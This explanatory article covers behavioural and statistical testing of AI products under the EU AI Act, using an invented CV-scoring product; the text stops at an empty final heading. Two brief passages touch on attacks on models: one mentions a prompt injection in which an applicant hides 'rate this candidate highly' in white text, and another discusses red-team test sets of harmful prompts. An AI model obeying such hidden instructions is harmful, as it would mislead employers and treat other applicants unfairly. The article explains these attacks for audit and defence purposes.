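# Testing AI products for consistency, robustness and edge cases in regulatory audits

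## What is tested, who tests it, and what the law asks

Behavioural testing means judging an AI product by what it does. The tester gives the product chosen inputs, records the outputs and compares them with what the product ought to do. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of the product's internal workings, since often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this difficulty as a reason for regulating AI, with hiring as one of its examples. Auditors use behavioural tests to learn whether a product gives the same answer to the same case, whether small changes to the input make it go wrong, and how it handles rare cases.

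The European Union is making part of this a legal duty. The AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems to make them suitably accurate and robust, and to keep their performance consistent for as long as they are in use. Under the Act, these companies are called providers, and the organisations that use the systems are called deployers.

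### The model and the product

An invented recruitment product illustrates what can be tested. It takes each applicant's CV and covering letter and returns a score from 0 to 100 and a summary of four or five sentences. The employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. For the others, a recruiter glances at the summary before sending a rejection. The Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so a real product like this would fall under the strict part of the Act.

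An AI product is everything the customer uses, and a model is one trained component of it. This product has two models. The first, which the vendor trained on past applications, produces the score. It is a predictive system, which means its output is a number or a label. The second is a large language model that the vendor rents from another company, and it writes the summary. It is a generative system, which means its output is text or, in other products, may be actions such as sending an email. The vendor has added a converter that turns uploaded files into plain text, a prompt (the standing instructions to the language model), a filter that removes remarks about health or religion, and the cut-off of 60.

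An audit has to test the whole product because many failures happen between its parts. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that one of the field's main difficulties is knowing whether testing the model is enough, since robustness failures can arise from interactions among layers and components. Suppose an applicant lays out a CV in two columns and the converter reads straight across the page, mixing the lines of one job with those of another. The scoring model may work very well on clean text and still give this applicant 48 where a one-column version would have earned 71. A tester who gives the model only clean text will miss the fault. Testing the model alone can also hide the effect of the cut-off, because a drift from 61 to 59 looks trivial as a change in score but means the applicant doesn't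 get an interview.

Testing the model alone can also make a product look worse than it is, because a filter or a human check may catch a fault that looks alarming in the model. Model tests are still useful for finding where a fault lies, and Owotogbe and colleagues allow an auditor to make a claim about a single component, but the conclusion then applies only to that component.

Rented components add another problem because the supplier can change them even when the vendor changes nothing. The same researchers asked 128 practitioners about 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, and the only entirely new requirement to emerge from the replies concerned external components and supply-chain dependencies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and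 other help the provider needs to comply. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, which include large language models.

### A test and an audit

A test is an observation under stated conditions. For example, a tester might reformat the CVs in 500 job applications without changing their content, submit the original and reformatted applications to version 4.2 of a recruitment product, and find that 31 applicants pass the cut-off with one CV but not the other. This result applies only to those 500 applications, that kind of change and that version of the product.

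An auditor judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated acceptance criteria. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when a tester adds random noise of a given severity to the pictures. For the recruitment product, a claim might be: "Version 4.2, used on English-language applications for office jobs, moves no more than 2 applicants in 100 across the cut-off when the layout of a CV changes but its content does not."

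In that sentence, English-language applications for office jobs are the domain of use, the described range of inputs and conditions for which the vendor intends the product. The change of layout is a perturbation, a controlled change that a tester makes to see how the output responds. Two in 100 is the acceptance threshold, which is meaningful only if somebody set it before the test. The 31 changed decisions in 500 come to 6.2 per cent, which is strong evidence against the claim. If the vendor had claimed 10 in 100, the same result would have supported the claim.

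Writing the claim down also shows what the test leaves out. Robustness is specific to a condition, so a product that handles changes in layout may still fail on spelling mistakes or blurred scans. An auditor therefore uses monitoring records, logs and documentation as well as tests, and has to state the limits of the conclusion. Some of the evidence will become outdated as the applicants or the model change.

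Practitioners in the survey agreed or strongly agreed that the proposed audit requirements are relevant and practicable in 81.2 per cent of 5,504 ratings. There is little experience of whether the requirements work, and the researchers point out that nobody has yet evaluated them in real robustness audits.

### Consistency, robustness and edge cases

Output consistency is the degree to which a system gives equivalent outputs when someone gives it the same case again, or an equivalent one. For the score, "equivalent" can mean the identical number, a number within (say) three points, or a number on the same side of the cut-off. The auditor has to choose, because a product may pass on the last and fail on the first. Two summaries are equivalent if they report the same facts about the candidate and leave the recruiter with the same impression, even if the wording differs, and somebody has to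 judge whether they do. Where a generative product acts, the natural comparison is between the results of its actions, such as whether each run sent the applicant an invitation. Consistency does not guarantee quality, since a product that gave every applicant a score of 40 would be perfectly consistent.

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain stated acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. A robust score stays within its tolerance after an irrelevant change, such as a new font, but still moves after a relevant one, such as the addition or removal of a licence that the job requires. A robust summary contains the same facts when the CV's format changes. Acceptable behaviour may include declining to answer, since passing an illegible scan to a human is better than giving it a confident score of 35.

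Official vocabulary for robustness is not settled. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide that divides robustness into several properties. Stability is the degree to which the output may change, in a controlled way, as inputs vary within a domain, and the guide links it to tasks such as classification. Sensitivity is similar but is usually expressed as a numerical limit. In the guide's example, an AI-controlled insulin pump must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses however its inputs change. For systems that act in several steps, the guide adds reachability, which is whether the system's decisions lead it to the states it should reach or into failure states it should avoid. Reachability extends robustness from single answers to agents, which are AI products that carry out tasks through sequences of actions.

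AESIA also separates local from global robustness. A local property is guaranteed only for inputs close to one tested case. For example, a classifier that recognises a car should still recognise it when someone rotates the picture by five degrees. A global property must hold for every valid input, so someone must first define the valid range. That is hard when individual features have no meaning of their own, as in free text such as a CV. The guide says providers of high-risk systems should verify both kinds, but acknowledges that local checks are more common because they are easier to specify.

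One of its worked examples shows how much the choice of perturbation can matter. A system classifies reports of wrongdoing as true or false. The tester randomly replaces 5 per cent of the words with others from a general Spanish vocabulary and studies how the classification changes. This test is easy to run, and it will reveal a system that relies on a single keyword. But a random word can also change what a report alleges, so a different classification may be correct.

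An edge case is a rare or extreme case that lies within the domain of use or at its boundary. For the score, it might be an applicant returning after fifteen years of caring for a relative, or one whose only degree comes from a university that no longer exists. The training data probably included few such people, yet they are within the product's domain of use. For the summary, it might be a CV whose dates contradict each other, where the summary should point out the contradiction rather than give one of the dates without comment. An application in Hungarian to a product intended for English falls outside the domain. Such an application tests whether the product can detect that it is out of domain, an ability that the Spanish guide expects of every high-risk system. The guide adds that wide local testing can reveal regions at the border of the domain where a system performs worse, which is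 a reason to put some of the test cases there.

### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can establish depends on their access, which Owotogbe and colleagues describe using three terms. Black-box access lets the auditor send queries and read the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its intermediate computations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data, and the results of the company's internal evaluations. An auditor may well have outside-the-box access without white-box access.

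An auditor can discover through queries alone that a two-column CV loses 23 points. To learn how many real applicants send two-column CVs, or whether the vendor rewrote the prompt halfway through the audit, the auditor needs logs and version records. Internals may help to explain a fault. For the summary, however, the vendor may have no internals to show, because it rents the language model and has only black-box access to it. The vendor's written agreement with the supplier matters in that case.

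EU law sets the order in which notified bodies, the outside organisations that EU states designate to assess products, get access to a provider's material. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary for its task, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It may require further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. These assessments therefore ordinarily rely on behavioural evidence and only exceptionally involve inspecting the model.

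### What Article 15 asks

Consistency and robustness tests mostly serve to check compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, cited here from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to "an appropriate level", and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. It also requires providers of systems that keep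 learning after sale to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, such as an applicant hiding the words "rate this candidate highly" in white type on a white page.

The Article sets no numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) accepts that a law for all AI systems has to be general, but finds both the definition of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified. The European standards meant to supply the detail are late. In the meantime, the Spanish guide refers to minimum reasonable, task-specific levels of robustness, set in advance in the system's own requirements. In practice, the provider sets the threshold. An assessor then has to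 decide whether the product meets the threshold and whether the threshold is defensible. Testing cannot settle the second question.

The word "consistently" in paragraph 1 of Article 15 can mislead test designers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives it its ordinary English meaning of stable or uniform performance. On that reading, paragraph 1 concerns whether the level of performance holds steady over time, not whether the same person gets the same answer. Suppose the recruitment product makes the correct interview decision for 900 of 1,000 applicants in January, and for 900 of the same 1,000 in June. Its accuracy is unchanged, but if the 100 errors in June fall on different people from the 100 in January, 200 applicants have had their decisions reversed. Paragraph 4 seems a better legal basis for a test that repeats the same case, because it refers to inconsistencies within the system, although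 Article 15 does not define the term. An auditor would do well to report both the accuracy and the number of reversed decisions.

*Regulating AI Agents* also criticises the Act for treating robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, to be achieved chiefly through redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms. For systems whose behaviour changes after release, the paper says, the Act addresses almost only feedback loops. The criticism is persuasive for agents, because a backup server does not help when an agent runs without interruption but does the wrong thing. It is less persuasive against the general wording of paragraph 1, which is broad enough to cover such behaviour if somebody specifies how to measure it.

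*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Article into checks an assessor can make: whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads or edge cases, whether it monitors for data drift, and whether it has injected faults in conditions close to real operation. For recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for providers. One is what limits the provider's consistency checks have, such as how often they are run, and how those limits affect its ability to maintain an appropriate level of robustness. Neither list specifies how many edge cases are enough or what failure rate is too high.

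Owotogbe and colleagues write that providers that breach the applicable obligations can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out two assessment routes under the Act and a rule for products that already have an assessment route under other laws.

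In the first route, internal control, the provider carries out the assessment alone. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. The second route, under Annex VII, involves a notified body with the powers of access described above. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the product again during these audits.

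The route depends on the use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and point 1 is biometrics, such as remote identification by face. Providers of biometric systems may choose either route if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that give products following them a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites them. If neither exists, or the provider has not applied them in full, the provider must go to a notified body. For points 2 to 8, which include education, employment and law enforcement, providers must use internal control.

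| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | Provider or notified body, at the provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, without them | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, including recruitment | Provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | As the law for that product provides | 2 August 2028 |

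The recruitment product therefore reaches the market on its vendor's own assessment, with no outside testing required beforehand. Later, a customer can require outside scrutiny by contract, or the national market surveillance authority can examine the product. The Commission can also move uses in points 2 to 8 to the notified-body route, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

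For AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, the assessment follows those laws and also covers the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at the German Accreditation Body, mapped these procedures in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* and criticised two features. First, several of the procedures lack the mandatory audits and surveillance of the quality management system that Annex VII contains. Second, where a product law requires no third-party assessment, the AI component does not count as high-risk, even if it makes the product more dangerous. They completed the article before the amendment of July 2026. The second criticism still applies, but the amendment largely meets the first, because Article 43 now adds an assessment of the quality management system and periodic audits to the product-law route.

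An assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A system that continues to learn may change without a new assessment if its provider determined and documented those changes at the first one.

### When the duties begin

These obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that July because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the obligations start once it found that standards and other tools were available, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. The obligations will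 therefore start even if the standards are not finished.

If the vendor lawfully puts the recruitment product on the market before 2 December 2027, the obligations apply only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that replaces its rented language model in 2028 will have to decide whether that is a significant change. The obvious first step would be to compare the old and new versions on the same job applications.

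## What a limited number of tests can prove

An auditor can test the recruitment product on far fewer job applications than employers will later submit. Suppose the auditor submits 300, and none of the summaries credits an applicant with a qualification that the CV lacks. The failure rate in use may still be above zero, since a sample of 300 would more often than not miss a fault that affects one summary in 500. Statistical theory gives an upper limit on the failure rate after such a result, but the limit is valid only if the tests are independent, the grader recognises failures, and the sample resembles the product's real use.

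### A clean run

Let p be the true failure rate. The product passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a product passes all 300 tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99 per cent, which is just enough to support a claim of "below 1 per cent". When the number of tests, n, is large and none fail, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

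Medical researchers have long used this formula. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive it for small trials of new treatments in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed. Drug-safety staff use the 3/n version when a side effect has not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

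If the auditor allows one failure, the left-hand side of the equation must also include the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)^(n−1), and the number of tests needed rises by more than half.

| Claim about the failure rate (95% confidence) | Tests needed if none may fail | Tests needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
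| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The longer test is less likely to reject a good product. A product that fails once in 10,000 cases easily meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. With 4,740 tests and one failure allowed, its chance of rejection falls to about 8 per cent. The auditor has to choose the plan in advance. An auditor who starts with the zero-failure plan but extends the test to 4,740 cases if one failure occurs would accept a product with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 about 7.6 per cent of the time, although the stated confidence level allows only 5 per cent.

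The 95 per cent describes how often the method errs. It is not the probability that this particular product meets the limit, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes those prior beliefs in the calculation, along with how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, and considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It would need 915 tests without a failure before approving the model. If the two possible rates were 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, it would need 9,204.

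### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years.

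That is the most favourable case. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The same fleet could drive that far in two months.

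A larger fleet of 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about three months, but the miles can be counted together only if the cars stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. A developer that installs new software every month may therefore never collect 275 million miles of evidence about any one version. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods as well, such as simulation and scenario tests, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

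### What the sample represents

Every bound in this section holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the cases. If the 300 applications came from one employer's January intake, the limit of 1 per cent applies to applications like those. It does not cover graduates who apply in summer, or an employer whose applicants mostly send scans.

Kaur describes an extreme case in which a fault affects only a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The product can pass any number of tests and still fail almost every time in use. To rule this out, the auditor needs a separate reason to believe that the test cases resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from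 ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. But an attacker chooses an input because it works, so a bound based on random draws gives little assurance about an applicant who hides white text on a white page.

*New Report*, a summary by the American standards agency NIST of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two things a test score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and its error bars are wider because they also account for the chance selection of test questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An auditor of the recruitment product will usually want generalized accuracy, because the product's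 future applicants are not in the test set.

### Small samples and comparisons

When a test does find failures, the auditor needs an interval around the observed rate. The usual formula is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For the earlier example of 31 changed decisions in 500 applications, the formula gives 4.1 to 8.3 per cent. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927 that works better for small samples, gives 4.4 to 8.7 per cent. With 500 cases, the two intervals differ little, and both lie well above the claimed 2 per cent.

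With 20 cases and no failures, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of zero width, as if the product were certain never to fail. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 per cent. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions on models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After n tests with no failures, the Bayesian calculation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which equals the exact non-Bayesian limit after n + 1 tests with no failures.

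A large test set may contain only a few tests for each group it covers. If 1,000 applications cover 20 occupations equally, each occupation has 50, and 50 tests without a failure only support a claim that the failure rate is below 5.8 per cent. A vendor that claims a failure rate below 1 per cent in every occupation needs 299 tests without a failure in each.

Comparing versions requires even larger samples. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new version has halved a failure rate of 1 per cent. That figure assumes the two versions are tested on separate cases. A vendor replacing its language model can use fewer tests by giving both versions the same applications, because the difficult CVs are then difficult for both and much of the random variation cancels out. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard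 intervals for such paired comparisons are also too narrow in small samples, and they provide a Bayesian alternative.

### Repeated runs of one case

Generative products can give different outputs for the same input, so testers often run each case several times. These runs are not independent. If the product garbles the summary of a badly scanned CV once, it is likely to do so again, and testers learn little from the second failure about how the product handles other applicants.

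The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from inconsistency on the same task. At ρ = 1, every run of a case gives the same result, so the extra runs add nothing. At ρ = 0, two runs of one case are no more alike than runs of two different cases. The design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 work by Kish on surveys, is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. For m runs per case it is

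1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose an auditor runs 200 cases 5 times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 333 independent tests. More runs of the same cases could never raise that number above 200 / 0.5 = 400. Testing 1,000 different cases once each would take about as much computing time and be equivalent to 1,000 independent tests, but it would not show how much the answers to one case vary. The loss can be large in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so they were equivalent to about 407 independent answers.

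When a test produces no failures, the auditor cannot estimate the correlation between runs of the same case, because every result is the same. The cautious solution is to count cases instead of runs. If none of 200 cases fails in any of its five runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5 per cent, whatever the correlation. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give a limit of 0.3 per cent, which is five times too low if the runs of each case always agree.

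Kaur found this ambiguity in a published safety result. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older language model, reported that four of 328 harmful prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would care about that missing figure because they receive individual responses. Cases written from one template cause the same problem as repeated runs. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a test set is as informative as a set of independent cases less than a third its size.

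Repeated runs make the estimate more precise when the claim is only about the 200 cases themselves, as with NIST's benchmark accuracy, because the choice of cases is then no longer a source of error.

### Errors by the grader

Somebody has to decide whether each output is a failure. For 3,000 summaries, that is often another language model. Graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The observed failure rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

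observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8 per cent of 1,000 summaries. The corrected failure rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5 per cent, so the uncorrected rate is more than twice as high as it should be. Of the 80 summaries flagged, about 32 are real failures and 48 are false alarms. For a product that fails often, the uncorrected rate is too low, because missed failures outnumber false alarms.

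When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If specificity were 0.94, the same 8 per cent would mean a true failure rate of 2.4 per cent, and at 0.96 it would mean 4.7 per cent. The auditor has to estimate both of the grader's error rates by comparing its decisions with careful human labels on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. In the example, with 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled acceptable summaries, the interval would run from zero to roughly 8 per cent. Raising the number of acceptable summaries to 1,000 would narrow it to about 1 to 6 per cent. The paper's rule for dividing the labelling work would put about eight acceptable summaries in the calibration set for every failure.

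In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a weaker grader, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95 per cent of the time. Even with the correction, a model grader may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues tried seven models as graders on one set of human preference votes, and none was accurate enough to improve on estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels. On an easier set, a small model was accurate enough. They also treat the human labels as correct. If people grade the outputs, an auditor can apply the same formula to their grades, but needs a better reference, such as the agreed verdict of a panel.

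The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between the calibration set and the test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (2026) gives an example in which a new version is 2 percentage points better than the old one. A model judge recognises 90 per cent of the old version's good outputs but only 87 per cent of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The measured change is then −0.25 points, so the improvement looks like a slight decline. Labelling outputs from both versions corrects this.

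Asking the same model to grade each output repeatedly helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A grader's consistency is also not evidence of its accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found two in commercial use that almost always repeated their verdicts but were strongly biased by the order in which two answers were presented. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb.

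When a grader flags no failures, the only property of the grader that affects the upper limit on the failure rate is its sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. If none of 300 outputs is flagged, the upper limit is 1 per cent for a grader that catches every failure, 1.1 per cent for one that catches 90 per cent of them, and 2 per cent for one that catches half.

### Very rare failures

Random sampling is impractical for measuring a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases, because estimating its rate to within 20 per cent takes about 960,000 tests. Importance sampling can reduce the number. The tester draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure by that case's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. If the altered distribution makes every failing case 1,000 times as likely, one test in ten fails, and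 fewer than 1,000 tests give the same precision.

The tester must be able to calculate both probabilities, and the altered distribution must include every kind of case that can fail. The calculation is often possible for image noise or the positions of cars in a simulator, but nobody can calculate the probability that an applicant will send a particular CV. If the altered distribution misses one kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and its error bars will not reflect the omission.

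Splitting the input space is less demanding. Suppose 2 per cent of applications arrive as scans, and the tester runs 500 scans and 500 typed applications. Fifty scans fail and no typed applications do. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.02 × 10 per cent, or 0.2 per cent. But 500 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent among typed applications, which are 98 per cent of the total. The tester has learned a lot about scans, but the bound on the overall rate still depends mainly on how many typed applications were tested. The estimate also relies on the 2 per cent being right. A draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), allows testers to divide the data into regions but requires them to justify the division so that it does not skew the evaluation.

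A tester can also split a rare event into stages. Suppose failure means that a harmless change of layout costs an applicant 40 points. The tester estimates how often the loss exceeds 10 points, then generates variants of those cases to see how often it exceeds 20, and so on up to 40. If the probability at each of the four stages is one in ten, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, which the tester can estimate with perhaps a few thousand tests. At every stage, the variants must keep the proportions found in real use. The method also works only for failures that build up gradually. If the file converter crashes on one unusual character, there are no smaller losses to lead the tester to the fault.

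Where none of this is possible, a tester can search for the failure directly. Suppose a search procedure would find a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one search that finds nothing then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean tests chosen in advance to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. To estimate the 90 per cent, the tester must try the procedure on models known to have the fault. If an expert makes 100 attempts and learns from each, they count as one search rather than 100 independent tests.

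### Statistical tests and formal proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. The verifier starts from the network's parameters and a precisely stated property, such as "the score moves by no more than three points while these four numerical inputs stay within these ranges". Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in those ranges or finds a counterexample. A proof needs no confidence level because it covers every input, including a one-in-a-billion case that a random sample would almost certainly miss. It applies only to the stated property and ranges, and only to the component the verifier analyzed, so a proof about the scoring model would not cover the file converter.

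The main obstacle to proving that a neural network has a property is the network's size. In a common type of network, each unit passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each unit has two modes, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units. Exact proof is most practical for small networks with few inputs, such as one that controls a pump. Approximate verifiers can handle larger networks, but they sometimes cannot decide whether a property holds. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the recruitment vendor cannot see those of the model it rents. A proof also requires a formal definition of the property, and nobody has one for "reports the same facts about the candidate".

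The number of tests needed for a statistical claim does not depend on the size of the model. Claiming with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 tests without a failure, whether the product has a thousand parameters or a trillion, although each test of the larger model takes more computation. ISO/IEC's draft treats formal and statistical methods as complementary, with formal methods demonstrating performance under local variation and statistical methods exploring the input space more widely. An auditor could, for example, draw 299 applications at random and try to prove for each that small changes in the numerical inputs cannot move the applicant across the cut-off. If all 299 proofs succeed, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the same guarantee holds for at least 99 per cent of applications from that source.

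## Repeated runs of the same case

Running the same case several times is the direct way to find out whether an applicant's result depends on chance. An auditor might submit the same application to the recruitment product five times and find that four summaries mention the applicant's nursing licence and one leaves it out. A recruiter sees only one summary, so the applicant's chance of being considered further may depend on which summary the product produced. Repeated runs add little to an estimate of how often the product fails across all its users, because runs of the same case tend to give similar results.

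### Why one input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours high scores. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(score / temperature). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

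A tester who wants repeatable outputs will set the temperature to zero if the product allows it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the long sums inside the model differently depending on the batch's size. The number of other people using the server can therefore change a token's score very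 slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on a different word. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batch sizes are the largest source of this variation.

Outputs can also vary for reasons outside the model. Many products look up documents or web pages before they answer, and Pan and colleagues point out that changes to these sources can directly affect the outputs. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though no single component has obviously failed. A supplier may also update a rented model without telling the vendor, so the same request reaches a different model in June than in May.

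The timing of the runs helps to separate these causes. Runs a few seconds apart mostly show the effects of random draws and rounding. Runs spread over several weeks also reflect changes in data and software. If the runs over several weeks disagree much more, the auditor can save the documents that the product retrieves in one run and supply them again a month later. Disagreement that persists with the same documents points to the model, the prompt or the server.

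### The Thinking Machines experiment

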